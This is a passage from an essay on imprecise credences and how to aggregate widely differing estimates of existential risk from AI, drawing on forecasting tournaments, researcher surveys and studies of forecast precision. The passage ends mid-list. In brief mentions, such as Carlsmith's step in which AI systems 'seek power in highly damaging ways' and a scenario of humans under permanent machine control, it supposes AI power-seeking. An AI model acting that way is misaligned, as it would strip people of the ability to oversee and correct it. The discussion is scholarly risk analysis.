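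None of your committee members would pay to avoid looking if they could decide alone afterwards. The member whose credence in X is 0.2 would reject the bet after seeing "X". After seeing "not X", this member would have a credence in heads of 0.8 and accept the bet, which would then be worth $6.40. Each side is equally likely to be up, so looking raises the expected value from $1 to $3.20. The member whose credence in X is 0.5 would accept the bet in either case, so looking would make no difference. Looking does harm only when the members must make a joint decision after the evidence has led them to disagree about the bet.

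If you could commit to accepting the bet whatever you saw, you would lose nothing by looking. The same difficulty arises with Elga's two bets, where a person would do better if she could settle both choices at the start. Maximality is less drastic than Gamma-maximin here, because it permits you to accept the bet after looking. But it also permits you to reject the bet, and so to lose an expected $1 by looking. Seamus Bradley and Katie Steele argue in later work that part, but not all, of Good's result holds for people with probability ranges.

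The harm also depends on where the interval lies. If your interval for X is [0.45, 0.55], your interval for heads after looking is also [0.45, 0.55]. The lowest expected value of the bet is $0.10, so you would still accept it. Suppose instead that your interval for X is [0.01, 0.2]. If you see "X", every committee member gives heads a probability of at most 0.2 and rejects the bet. If you see "not X", they all give heads a probability of at least 0.8 and accept. Every member thinks that looking is worth at least $2.20 more than betting blind, even though your interval for heads becomes wider whichever side you see.

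A person who has no credence in X faces a version of White's problem. She starts with a credence of 0.5 in heads, because she knows the coin is fair. When she sees "X", she becomes certain that the coin landed heads if and only if X is true. She then has to either keep her credence of 0.5 in heads and adopt the same credence in X, which she had refused to do, or give up her credence in heads too. She cannot use conditioning to decide, because p(H and Y) is half of p(X), and she has no value for p(X).

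Someone who privately has a credence of 5% in X but withholds the number doesn't have this difficulty. She can condition on what she sees, reject the bet if it is on X and accept it if it is on not-X. Someone with the interval [0.01, 0.2] can do the same, even though she has no single number to withhold.

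## How far estimates of existential risk differ and what the spread measures

Published estimates of existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects, can differ by a factor of a hundred or more. They differ most for artificial intelligence (AI) and engineered diseases, and much less for natural dangers such as asteroids. Everyone who contributed an estimate may have a sharp credence, so the spread is not by itself a credal interval.

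### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, ran this tournament from June to October 2022. The 169 forecasters gave probabilities for threats to humanity, debated them in teams and revised their answers. Some were experts on a particular threat, and others were superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions, mostly about short-term political and economic events.

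According to Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, the main question was how likely AI is to cause human extinction, or to reduce the world's population below 5,000, by a given year. For 2100, the median answer was 3% among 29 AI experts and 0.38% among 88 superforecasters.

Estimates varied widely within each group, which the medians don't show. Narayanan and Kapoor report in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that the AI experts' lower quartile was 0.25% and their upper quartile was 12%, 48 times as high. The superforecasters' upper quartile was 1%, and their lower quartile was too close to zero to read off the published graph. The experts' upper quartile was therefore at least a hundred times the superforecasters' lower quartile. Participants had months to persuade each other and could earn money by doing so, but few changed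 their minds.

The groups disagree partly about timing. In a follow-up survey, the institute asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can cheaply replace human labour, arrives by 2070.

| Median probability of extinction | Superforecasters | AI experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 2100, with no assumption about AGI | 0.225% | 2% | 9 |
| By 2100, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 1% | 6% | 6 |
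| By 2200, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 3% | 7% | 2.3 |

Under the assumption and with an extra century, the experts' median is only about twice the superforecasters'. Much of the original disagreement therefore seems to be about how soon AI could become lethal. This conclusion is tentative because only 21 to 23 experts answered and the follow-up questions defined extinction less carefully.

### Surveys and panels since 2023

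The largest surveys of AI researchers come from the research group AI Impacts, which contacts people who have published in leading outlets. One of its questions is how likely progress in AI is to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The question has no time limit, and it includes outcomes in which people survive but are disempowered. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports that 1,321 researchers answered this question in 2023. Their mean answer was 16.2%, and the middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%.

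AI Impacts repeated the survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news article, the mean rose slightly to 18.3%, while the median doubled. Across three versions of the question, 51% of researchers gave a probability of at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%. Only about a tenth of those invited replied, and the sample probably includes too few researchers from the leading AI companies.

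In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of AI experts a different question, how likely AI is to directly cause a catastrophe in which more than 10% of the world's people die within five years. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives two sets of their estimates, one assuming that AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030 and one assuming that by then it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

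| People asked | Date | Outcome | Deadline | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts in the tournament | 2022 | Extinction, or fewer than 5,000 survivors | 2100 | 3% |
| Superforecasters in the tournament | 2022 | Extinction, or fewer than 5,000 survivors | 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI researchers | 2023 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | None | 5% |
| AI researchers | December 2024 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | None | 10% |
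| AI expert panel, slow progress | May–June 2026 | Over 10% of people die | 2100 | 2% |
| AI expert panel, rapid progress | May–June 2026 | Over 10% of people die | 2100 | 10% |

Estimates differ partly because they cover different outcomes. In the 2022 tournament, the AI experts' median probabilities for 2100 were 12% for the death of more than 10% of people and 3% for extinction. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, which uses a lower threshold, reports that 272 experts gave 18 of 24 types of AI risk at least a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years. The University of Queensland (2026) explains that "catastrophic" here means more than a million deaths, about one person in 8,000, or more than $100 billion in losses.

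Individuals' estimates are even harder to compare. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, puts the probability of extinction from AI within the next decade above 10%. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) gives two higher estimates. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, said about 50% without giving a deadline. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Someone who accepts Williams's estimate and thinks regulation or a slowdown is 50% likely could put the overall probability anywhere from 35% to 85%, depending on how dangerous they think AI would be with those measures.

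At the extremes, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) cites the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy's estimate of 99% and the AI researcher Yann LeCun's view that the probability is effectively zero. According to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, called a 10% risk within a decade "not an unreasonable estimate" but also said "Nobody knows how to estimate it". Carr's view allows for both statements.

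Estimates also depend on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that an audience at Harvard, asked nearly the same question as the AI researchers, gave a mean estimate of 50.5% before the event began. People who attend an event about existential risk or choose to study AI are not a random sample.

### Asteroids and other threats

Estimates of asteroid risk have a firmer basis. As Narayanan and Kapoor explain, scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and can model how impacts become less frequent as their energy rises. They can extend this pattern to impacts larger than any on record and use physics to estimate how large an impact it would take to cause a global catastrophe.

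Suppose this method gives one such impact every 500,000 years on average. The chance of one in the next 75 years is about 75/500,000, or 0.015%. If the true rate is half or double that, the chance is 0.0075% or 0.03%. Experts can still disagree about the rate, but they can trace their disagreement to particular observations or assumptions. In the tournament, by contrast, the teams discussing AI argued about whether it could reach people in remote places and whether it would need to succeed only once. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should not base policy on the resulting estimates.

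The philosopher Toby Ord published estimates for several threats in *The Precipice* (2020), and Hadshar sets them beside the superforecasters' medians.

| Threat | Superforecasters, by 2100 | Ord, by 2120 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 0.074% | 0.1% | 1.4 |
| Causes not due to humans | 0.0043% | 0.01% | 2.3 |
| AI | 0.38% | 10% | 26 |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.01% | 3.3% | 330 |

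Ord estimated the probability that humanity's long-term potential will be destroyed, which is broader than extinction, so some of the difference comes from the definitions. This could matter a good deal for AI, since people might survive under the permanent control of machines. The estimates for nuclear weapons match closely even though there is no long record of nuclear wars to extrapolate from, which shows that people can agree on a number without having good data.

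### Disagreement, uncertain inputs and credal intervals

A range of probabilities can describe disagreement between people, one person's uncertainty about the numbers she puts into a model, or a credal interval. None of these implies another.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith estimated the risk from AI up to 2070 by multiplying the probabilities of a series of steps, each conditional on the earlier ones. He gave a 65% chance that powerful goal-directed AI systems would be feasible, 80% that there would be strong incentives to build them, 40% that safe versions would be much harder to build than dangerous but attractive ones, and 65% that some systems would seek power in highly damaging ways. The product is about 14%.

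Suppose someone thinks the third number should be 20% or 60% but accepts the other three. The product is then 6.8% or 20.3%. If she considers the two values equally likely, she has a sharp credence of 13.5%, the average. If she has no view about how likely each value is, she has a credal interval from 6.8% to 20.3%.

A credal interval can also arise when every input is a precise probability. If a person assigns precise probabilities to X and to Y but has no idea how the two claims are related, they can only give a range for the probability of "X and Y".

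Disagreement between people is separate from the width of each person's interval. Four forecasters might have sharp credences of 0.01%, 0.4%, 3% and 12%, with the highest 1,200 times the lowest. But everyone in a group could also have the same credal interval, [0.1%, 20%], and not disagree at all. If a survey then required a single number, one of them might write 0.5% and another 15%, a 30-fold difference between two people with the same opinion. Readers of a survey that collects only single numbers cannot distinguish this case from real disagreement, and some of the spread among AI researchers' estimates could have arisen this way.

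Kauk put the AI Impacts question to 241 large language models and also asked each for a range that it was 90% confident contained the probability. The models' median estimate was 10%, and the middle 90% of estimates ran from 3.5% to 15.8%. Newer models agreed more with each other but stated wider ranges. The standard deviation of the estimates fell from 5.5 percentage points for models released before 5 March 2026 to 3.4 points for later ones. Over the same period, the upper ends of the models' own ranges rose, while the lower ends hardly moved.

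Kauk warns that the models' answers are not beliefs and probably echo human writing, including earlier surveys. The ranges also aren't credal intervals, because being 90% confident that the probability lies between two bounds makes sense only if there is a correct probability to be uncertain about. Levi denied that there is one in cases of indeterminacy.

### When disagreement should widen a credence

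Suppose someone puts the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3% and learns that a colleague puts it at 0.4%. She could keep her estimate, move it towards his, or adopt the interval [0.4%, 3%].

A person who disagrees with someone else's estimate has no reason to change her own if he was answering a different question, or if she had already taken his opinion into account. She may also have evidence that he lacks. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* found that many AI experts have had little exposure to the central ideas of AI safety, so a person who knows those ideas well could give less weight to their opinions. But sceptics have a similar explanation for high estimates. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that people who already believe AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and then mostly hear from others who agree. A person who accepts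 only the explanation that supports her own view has no good reason to be confident in it.

A forecaster has the strongest case for changing her mind when a colleague who disagrees has the same evidence and is equally good at assessing it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Elkin and Wheeler (2016) recommend adopting a range in such disagreements, even when both people started with a single probability. Whether she should follow this advice depends on why they disagree. If one of them has misjudged evidence that supports a definite number, she can average their estimates, weighted by how likely each is to be right. If both were careful and the evidence doesn't single out a number, an interval describes her position better.

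An interval that covers everybody's opinion, however, depends only on the lowest and highest estimates. If 99 people have a credence of 3% and one has a credence of 99%, the interval runs from 3% to 99%, while the mean is only about 4%. With Yampolskiy and LeCun both included, an interval for AI risk would run from roughly 0% to 99%. Anyone who widens her credence therefore has to decide whose opinions to include. That choice is less demanding than giving everybody an exact weight, but it can change the result a lot.

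### Levi's comparison between a person and a group

Levi argued that a set of probability functions represents a divided group better than a single function does. Suppose one of a minister's two advisers puts a risk at 0.4% and the other puts it at 12%. The average is 6.2%, which neither adviser believes, and a minister who hears only the average cannot tell that they disagree. A set containing both functions preserves the disagreement as well as what they agree on, such as that the risk is below 15%.

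Levi extended this to individuals whose own judgements conflict. A minister who finds both advisers' arguments convincing and cannot decide between them is divided much as the advisers are. If a single probability function misrepresents the pair of advisers, it also seems to misrepresent her.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a 1989 theorem by Seidenfeld, Kadane and Schervish as support for representing a group's beliefs with a set of probability functions. The theorem concerns the Pareto condition, which requires a group to prefer one option to another if every member does. They proved that when members differ in both their credences and their values, no single probability function combined with a single set of values meets this condition, unless both are copied from one member.

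To see how averaging can go wrong, suppose Maya and Tom are deciding whether to move their shop to a village. Maya wants the village to grow and thinks it will, while Tom wants it to stay small and thinks it will. Both assign a value of 0 to not moving.

| | Value of moving if the village grows | Value of moving if it stays small | Probability of growth | Expected value of moving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
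| Maya | 10 | −12 | 0.8 | 5.6 |
| Tom | −12 | 10 | 0.2 | 5.6 |
| Average | −1 | −1 | 0.5 | −1 |

Both want to move, but someone who averages their credences and their values will tell them to stay.

This supports Levi less than it first appears to. Maya and Tom agree only because each expects something the other thinks unlikely, so their agreement may not deserve much respect. The problem also disappears if everyone has the same values, and people who disagree about the probability of extinction often agree about how bad it would be. When values are shared, an option that has a higher expected value than its rival under every member's credences also has a higher expected value under any weighted average of them.

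Supporters of averaging can also argue that it improves accuracy. In the 2022 tournament, the median forecast was more accurate than the individual forecasts by about one standard deviation, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. This evidence comes from short-term questions with known answers. Averaging works well when some people's estimates are too high and others' are too low, but Narayanan and Kapoor note that forecasters of AI risk may share biases, which averaging would preserve.

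Two advisers may have no joint opinion about which of them is right, but a minister can ask herself how likely each is to be right. If she has an answer, she can average their numbers. Levi's argument applies to her only if she has no answer or thinks neither number is right.

### Three ways to average four estimates

Suppose she averages the four forecasters' estimates of 0.01%, 0.4%, 3% and 12%. The mean is their sum divided by four, or 3.9%. The median is halfway between the middle two, or 1.7%. The geometric mean is the fourth root of their product, or 0.6%. The table also shows what happens if the lowest or highest estimate changes.

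| | Original estimates | Lowest falls to 0.0001% | Highest rises to 48% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 3.9% | 3.9% | 12.9% |
| Median | 1.7% | 1.7% | 1.7% |
| Geometric mean | 0.6% | 0.2% | 0.9% |

The mean depends mostly on the highest estimate. The geometric mean gives a fall from 0.01% to 0.0001% the same weight as any other hundredfold change, and a single answer of 0% makes it zero. Some AI researchers in the 2023 survey answered 0%, so their geometric mean would be zero even though their median was 5%.

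Another defect of the geometric mean of probabilities is that the results for extinction and survival don't add up to 100%. The same forecasters' probabilities of survival are 99.99%, 99.6%, 97% and 88%, with a geometric mean of 96.0%. Added to the geometric mean for extinction, this makes only 96.6%. Taking the geometric mean of the odds instead solves this problem, giving probabilities of 0.64% for extinction and 99.36% for survival.

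The right average depends on its purpose. The median is a reasonable summary of what a typical forecaster thinks. Some people prefer to combine forecasts with the geometric mean of odds because it gives equal importance to extreme estimates in both directions. But someone calculating an expected value needs the arithmetic mean, weighted by how likely they think each estimate is to be right.

Suppose someone flips a fair coin to choose which of two urns to draw a ball from. Each urn holds 100 balls, of which 1 is white in the first urn and 81 are white in the second. In 1,000 repetitions, about 500 draws come from each urn, producing about 5 + 405 = 410 white balls. The probability of white is therefore 41%, the arithmetic mean of 1% and 81%. The geometric mean is 9%, and the geometric mean of odds gives about 17%. A person who used 17% would be willing to sell a ticket that pays $100 on white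 for $20, and would lose an average of $21 per ticket.

The choice of average affects whether she should take the precaution that costs 2 and prevents a loss of 100, which is worth taking if the probability of the loss is above 2%. If she thinks each of the four forecasters is equally likely to be right, her credence is 3.9% and she should take it. If she mistakenly used the median or the geometric mean, she would decline. But the weights are arbitrary. If she gives the forecaster who said 12% a weight of only 5% and divides the rest equally among the others, her credence falls below 2% and she should decline.

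### Inputs that span orders of magnitude

Multiplying several very uncertain inputs moves the mean and the median proportionally further apart. Suppose a disaster requires three steps, and a person thinks each step's probability is equally likely to be 1%, 10% or 100%, independently of the others. The mean is 37% for one step and 0.37 × 0.37 × 0.37, or 5.1%, for all three. The median is 10% for one step and 0.1% for all three, so the mean goes from about 4 times the median to about 50 times.

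| Number of steps | Median | Mean | Mean divided by median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 37% | 3.7 |
| 2 | 1% | 13.7% | 13.7 |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.1% | 51 |

With three steps, there are 27 equally likely combinations of inputs. In 23 of them, the probability of disaster is 1% or less. In one, every step is certain, and this combination accounts for nearly three quarters of the mean probability. She can therefore think the risk is probably tiny and still have a credence of 5.1% in disaster.

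The result also depends on how the inputs are related. If she thinks all three must have the same value, the probability of disaster is 0.0001%, 0.1% or 100%. The median is still 0.1%, but the mean is now 33%.

For a single choice, only the mean matters. If the inputs are independent, she should take the precaution that costs 2, because it prevents an expected loss of 5.1, for an average gain of 3.1. The whole distribution matters if she can investigate first. If she could learn the true inputs, she would take the precaution only in the four combinations where the probability of disaster is at least 10%. Her average gain would rise to about 4.5, so the information would be worth up to about 1.5. A person who is certain that the risk is exactly 5.1% would make the same initial choice but pay nothing to investigate.

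All these calculations require her to know how likely each input is. If she can say only that each step's probability is somewhere between 1% and 100%, the probability of disaster could be anything from 0.0001% to 100%. This range is a credal interval, and she can't calculate a mean from it until she assigns weights to the possible values.

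## Whether finer probability estimates carry information

Suppose a forecaster says "between 0% and 14%" when she would otherwise have said 3%. If she had no good reason to prefer 3% to 10%, the range leaves out nothing useful. But if her exact numbers tend to be closer to the truth than the middle of the range, people who hear only the range lose information. Researchers can test this by comparing the accuracy of exact and coarse forecasts of events whose outcomes they now know.

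### Rounding geopolitical forecasts

Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, made this comparison with 888,328 forecasts by 1,832 people in the Good Judgment Project. The project competed in a tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency from 2011 to 2015. The 380 questions had yes-or-no answers, such as whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb before a certain date. On average, people made their forecasts 76 days before the question closed.

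The researchers divided the 0% to 100% scale into bins and rounded each forecast to the midpoint of its bin. With three bins, which correspond to "low", "moderate" and "high" confidence, every forecast above 67% became 83.3%. Two bins correspond to phrases such as "we judge that", which imply only that a claim is probably true. Seven bins correspond to official guidelines for intelligence analysts, which use seven categories from "remote" to "almost certain".

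The researchers measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, so a lower score is better. Rounding can improve this score if people are overconfident. Suppose rounding changes a forecast of 95% to 83.3%. If such events happen 95% of the time, the expected score worsens from 0.0475 to 0.061. If they happen only 80% of the time, it improves from 0.18 to 0.16.

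In practice, rounding made forecasts worse on average. The last three columns show the average increase in the Brier score across questions.

| Forecasters | Original Brier score | Seven equal bins | Three bins | Two bins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.153 | 1.9% | 11.8% | 31.4% |
| Untrained, working alone | 0.189 | 0.5% | 5.9% | 15.0% |
| Trained, working in teams | 0.136 | 3.3% | 17.8% | 48.6% |
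| Superforecasters | 0.093 | 40.4% | 236.1% | 562.0% |

Most people lost little accuracy with seven bins but a substantial amount with two or three. The superforecasters, the top 2% of performers each year, lost far more, though percentage increases in their scores exaggerate the loss because those scores were often already close to 0. If a superforecaster gives 2% to an event that doesn't happen, her score is 0.0004. Rounding to seven bins raises it to 0.005, which is nearly 13 times as much but still tiny. The median increases for superforecasters, which such cases affect less, were 10% with seven bins, 55% with three and 142% with two.

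Friedman and colleagues also estimated how few bins each person's forecasts could be sorted into without a detectable loss of accuracy. The average for superforecasters was 11.3, which makes each bin about nine percentage points wide. For a typical forecaster outside this group, the paper's regressions imply fewer than four bins. These estimates depend partly on how many questions a person answered, because a small loss can go undetected in a short record. An hour of training in probability raised the number by a little over half a bin, while education and numeracy made no clear difference.

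The study is good evidence that skilled forecasters' probability estimates carry more information than terms like "likely" or "high confidence". It doesn't show that forecasters can distinguish a 62% chance from a 63% chance, and three quarters of the forecasts were multiples of 5%.

The study also doesn't directly compare sharp credences with credal intervals. To score each bin, the researchers had to turn it into a single number, and they chose the midpoint on the assumption that every value in the bin was equally likely. Someone whose credal interval runs from 29% to 42% makes no such assumption and has not forecast 35.5%, so the study doesn't show that her interval is a mistake. But if she would say 31% when pressed for a number, the results suggest that a listener may benefit from hearing the 31% as well as the interval.

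Vague words can lose more information than rounding does, because listeners may not know what range the speaker means. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put the plan's chance of success at about 30%. They told President Kennedy that it had "a fair chance of success", which he took to mean the odds were favourable. Even a wide numerical range, such as 20% to 40%, would have prevented this misunderstanding.

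### Combining best guesses with ranges

Lyon tested whether ranges contain information that best guesses don't. He paid 350 people in the United States a dollar each to answer 30 questions about events in the next month, including political events, album sales and the Academy Awards. For each question, they gave a lower probability, an upper probability and a best guess.

Lyon thought that people with more specific evidence would give narrower ranges, so he weighted each best guess by 1 minus the width of its range. Suppose Ann's best guess is 75% with a range of 60% to 80%, and Bob's is 20% with a range of 10% to 90%. Ann's weight is 0.8 and Bob's is 0.2. The weighted average is 0.8 × 75% + 0.2 × 20% = 64%, while the ordinary average is 47.5%.

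Across the 30 questions, the weighted averages had Brier scores 7.6% better than the ordinary averages of the best guesses, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.2% to 11.1%. When Lyon used the midpoints of the ranges instead of the best guesses, with the same weights, the scores improved by only 4.8%. The widths of the ranges therefore added information to the best guesses, which themselves contained information that was not in the midpoints.

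This supports asking forecasters for both a range and a number, although it is only one experiment, and Lyon says it should be repeated. The formula also shows how a wide range differs from a refusal. Bob's range is 80 percentage points wide, but his opinion still gets some weight. If his range had been 0% to 100%, his weight would have been 0, and the result would have been the same as if he had refused to answer.

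The formula would need changes before anyone used it for very small probabilities. It gives a weight of about 0.99 to a forecaster whose range for extinction is 0.0001% to 1%, and 0.998 to one whose range is 0.4% to 0.6%. These weights are almost identical, even though the top of the first range is 10,000 times the bottom and the top of the second is only 1.5 times the bottom.

### Forecasts close to zero

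Many estimates of existential risk are so low that they would fall in the same bin in the rounding study. The 2022 tournament's two median estimates of extinction from AI, 0.38% and 3%, both fall in the lowest of the seven bins, which ends at about 14%, and they would still share a bin if there were eleven.

But equal bins seem too coarse for small probabilities, at least when the forecaster is very good. Rounding superforecasters' most extreme forecasts, those in the lowest and highest of the seven bins, worsened their Brier scores by an average of 86%. Rounding those in the middle bin worsened them by less than 2%. US intelligence analysts' official scale also has seven categories, but its lowest covers only 1% to 5% and its highest 95% to 99%. Rounding to this scale worsened superforecasters' scores across all their forecasts by an average of 6%, compared with 40% for equal bins.

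The evidence for other forecasters is mixed. According to the US Holocaust Memorial Museum, Friedman said that the gains from precision were especially large for very rare events. But ordinary forecasters' extreme estimates were apparently often too extreme. For forecasters as a whole, rounding the most extreme forecasts improved the median Brier score by 0.5% and the median logarithmic score, which penalizes confident mistakes more severely, by 7.5%.

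The study doesn't show whether anyone can distinguish a risk of 0.4% from one of 0.01%. Its finest scale uses whole percentages, and forecasts of 0% were changed to 1% before logarithmic scores were calculated. Its results for small probabilities are therefore mostly about the difference between 1% or 2% and 7%.

### Lewis's argument and DiGiovanni's reply

*Should you go with your best guess?* quotes Lewis, who argues that people who give precise forecasts on hard geopolitical questions do better than chance. Lewis argues that working out which actions will do more good in the long run involves similar challenges and similar thinking, so precise guesses about that should also be "better than nothing".

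DiGiovanni replies that doing better than chance is the wrong test. Someone with a range is not choosing a number at random, so a precise forecast could beat a random one without beating a range. The rounding study helps Lewis answer this objection because it compares exact forecasts with coarser ones. It supports his claim, at least in geopolitics, that people who refuse to be precise can throw away information.

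DiGiovanni accepts something like this for geopolitics but doubts that it carries over to the far future. Nobody has checked superforecasters' predictions about the far future, which may depend on unprecedented events such as the arrival of AI far more capable than people. Anyone who relies on their record has to judge how much of their skill would transfer, and DiGiovanni thinks this judgement should itself be highly imprecise. Intuitions can also be worse than useless in some fields. DiGiovanni cites Tetlock's finding that undergraduates forecast less accurately than a "dart-throwing chimp", and studies of overconfidence about the stock market.

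Decisions about the future also depend on many uncertain claims at once, so moderate imprecision about each can compound. Suppose a disaster requires four steps, and a person gives each step a probability of 40% to 60% if the earlier ones have happened. Her interval for the disaster is then 0.4⁴ to 0.6⁴, or about 2.6% to 13%. The top of each step's interval is 1.5 times the bottom, but the top of the disaster's interval is about five times the bottom.

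DiGiovanni adds that past success with one or two decimal places doesn't justify unlimited precision. The rounding study supports this, since superforecasters' average of 11.3 bins is much coarser than whole percentages. Lewis's argument is a good reason to ask for best guesses on unfamiliar questions, but it doesn't show that anyone should base a decision on a small difference between two of them.

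### The tournament's short-run forecasts

The 2022 tournament offered a more direct way to assess forecasters of existential risk, because they also answered questions about the near future. If those who did best on these questions had mostly given high estimates of long-run risk, or mostly low ones, this would be some evidence about whom to trust. Such evidence would be valuable because discussion had changed few participants' minds.

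Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* checks forecasts on 38 questions that had known answers by mid-2025. Superforecasters and subject experts were about equally accurate overall, and both did much better than educated members of the public. However, individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that continued the current trend. The institute explains that these rules did well partly because many questions concerned slow trends or unlikely events that didn't happen.

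Superforecasters and experts both underestimated progress in AI. In July 2025, AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Superforecasters had given this outcome a probability of 2.3%, and experts 8.6%. Across this and three other AI benchmarks, superforecasters assigned an average probability of 9.7% to the results that occurred, and experts assigned 24.6%.

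The superforecasters' errors weaken any argument for low AI risk that depends on slow progress, but they are not enough to conclude that the superforecasters' low risk estimates are also mistaken. These four results are closely related, so they are closer to one surprise than to four independent ones. Someone can also expect rapid progress and still think that AI is unlikely to kill everyone.

Accuracy on the 38 questions had close to zero correlation with estimates of each long-run risk, and none of the correlations was statistically significant. Short-run accuracy has so far given little help in choosing between the long-run estimates, though some may still be better than others. More questions will have answers in 2030, including one about whether artificial general intelligence exists by then.

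Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, acknowledged that forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to existential risk, because feedback on accuracy is slow and it is hard to find short-run questions that stand in for long-run outcomes.

The tournament tried to get around the delay by rewarding people for predicting one another's long-run forecasts, a method called reciprocal scoring. It has worked about as well as ordinary scoring in some settings, such as forecasting the effects of COVID-19 policies. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor object that the method assumes people can get closer to the truth by trying harder. They also worry that future forecasters will start from the published medians and adjust them slightly, which would make estimates agree more closely without making them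 more informative.

### A forecaster who never goes below 1%

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that nobody could tell from a track record whether a forecaster exaggerates small risks. They imagine two forecasters, F and G. F always gives the true probability, and so does G, except that G says 1% whenever the true probability is lower. The true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. They ask how many forecasts a judge would need to have a 95% chance of seeing F score better than G.

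They calculate that the judge would need about a hundred million forecasts under the logarithmic score and about a trillion under the Brier score. Call G's minimum ε, which is 0.01 here. The minimum affects only a fraction ε of the questions and makes little difference to the score on those. F's average advantage over all the questions is therefore of the order of ε² under the logarithmic score and ε³ under the Brier score. Luck makes individual scores vary by much more than this, so the number of forecasts needed grows like 1/ε⁴ or 1/ε⁶. (These are rough figures that leave out constants. Including them gives about two billion and two trillion.)

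However, the calculation assumes that F and G answer different questions, so most of the luck comes from questions on which G's minimum makes no difference. If they answer the same questions, as people in a tournament usually do, they get the same score on every question whose true probability is at least 1%, and the judge can ignore those questions.

The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what happened. For an event with true probability p below ε, F scores about ε − p higher than G if the event doesn't happen and ln(ε/p) lower if it does. Averaged over all questions, F gains about ε²/2 and loses about ε²/4, for a net advantage of about ε²/4. The variance of the difference in scores is also about ε²/4 per question.

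For F to have a 95% chance of being ahead after N questions, F's expected lead must be about 1.645 standard deviations:

N × ε²/4 = 1.645 × √(N × ε²/4)

N = 4 × 1.645² / ε² ≈ 10.8/ε²

With ε = 0.01, the judge needs about 108,000 questions instead of a hundred million. The same method gives about 8.1/ε², or 81,000, for the Brier score. Both figures are approximate because they assume F's lead follows a bell curve. Only about 1,080 of the 108,000 events have a true probability below 1%, and about five of those happen, so the lead depends on a handful of events. A more exact calculation for the logarithmic score gives about 140,000.

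The judge can do better still by looking only at the questions to which G answered 1%, since only these matter. About 1,400 of them would be enough. On average, these events will happen half as often as G predicts.

Larger exaggerations are easier to detect. Narayanan and Kapoor also describe one forecaster who puts the risk from AI at 1% and another who puts it at one in a million. Suppose the first forecaster gives a probability of 1% to each of 300 independent events whose true probability is one in a million. Almost certainly none will happen, but if 1% were right, the chance of that would be only 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore go too far when they call systematic overestimation of small risks "simply empirically undetectable".

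It would take about 30,000 questions on rare events to show that a forecaster who says 0.01% is overestimating a one-in-a-million risk. The Good Judgment Project study had 380 questions, and the check on the 2022 tournament had 38. The questions would also have to resemble existential risk closely enough for skill to transfer. A forecaster might predict rare election results or bank failures very well and still overestimate the danger from AI a hundredfold.

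Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that scoring rules also encourage high estimates. The logarithmic score infinitely penalizes a forecaster who gives a probability of 0 to something that happens. They say that a forecaster with a range of estimates should therefore report the high end, but explain in a footnote that the score rewards reporting the mean. A forecaster who thinks the true probability is equally likely to be 0.0001% or 1% should report about 0.5%. A reader who sees only that number cannot tell that she thinks the risk may well be far smaller.

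## Whether a wide spread of estimates justifies giving no number

Estimates of existential risk from AI run from roughly 0% to 99%. Someone who thinks this spread discredits the numbers could draw any of four conclusions:

1. The evidence supports no single number.
2. The evidence supports no range either.
3. Nobody should publish a number.
4. No number should justify a costly or coercive policy.

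Levi would say that unclear evidence can support a range without supporting a single number. A researcher might have a well-supported credence of 5% but not share it with newspapers because readers would misunderstand it. A police officer can be 60% confident that a suspect is guilty, and tell her colleagues so, without thinking that a court should convict him.

A wide spread of estimates is decent evidence against any single number, at least where forecasters have the same information and have taken the same care, but it is poor evidence against a range. The fact that someone has said 99% doesn't show that 99% is a reasonable reading of the evidence. Whether to publish a number, or base a policy on one, also depends on how people react to numbers and on what governments owe to the people they restrict.

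### Narayanan and Kapoor's argument

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue against using these numbers in policy in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, which they published in 2024. Their argument has roughly six steps:

1. A government that limits people's freedom has to justify this to them, and it may not rely on controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject.
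2. If the justification depends on a probability, somebody has to be able to explain where the probability came from.
3. Past events cannot provide the explanation, because nothing similar enough has happened.
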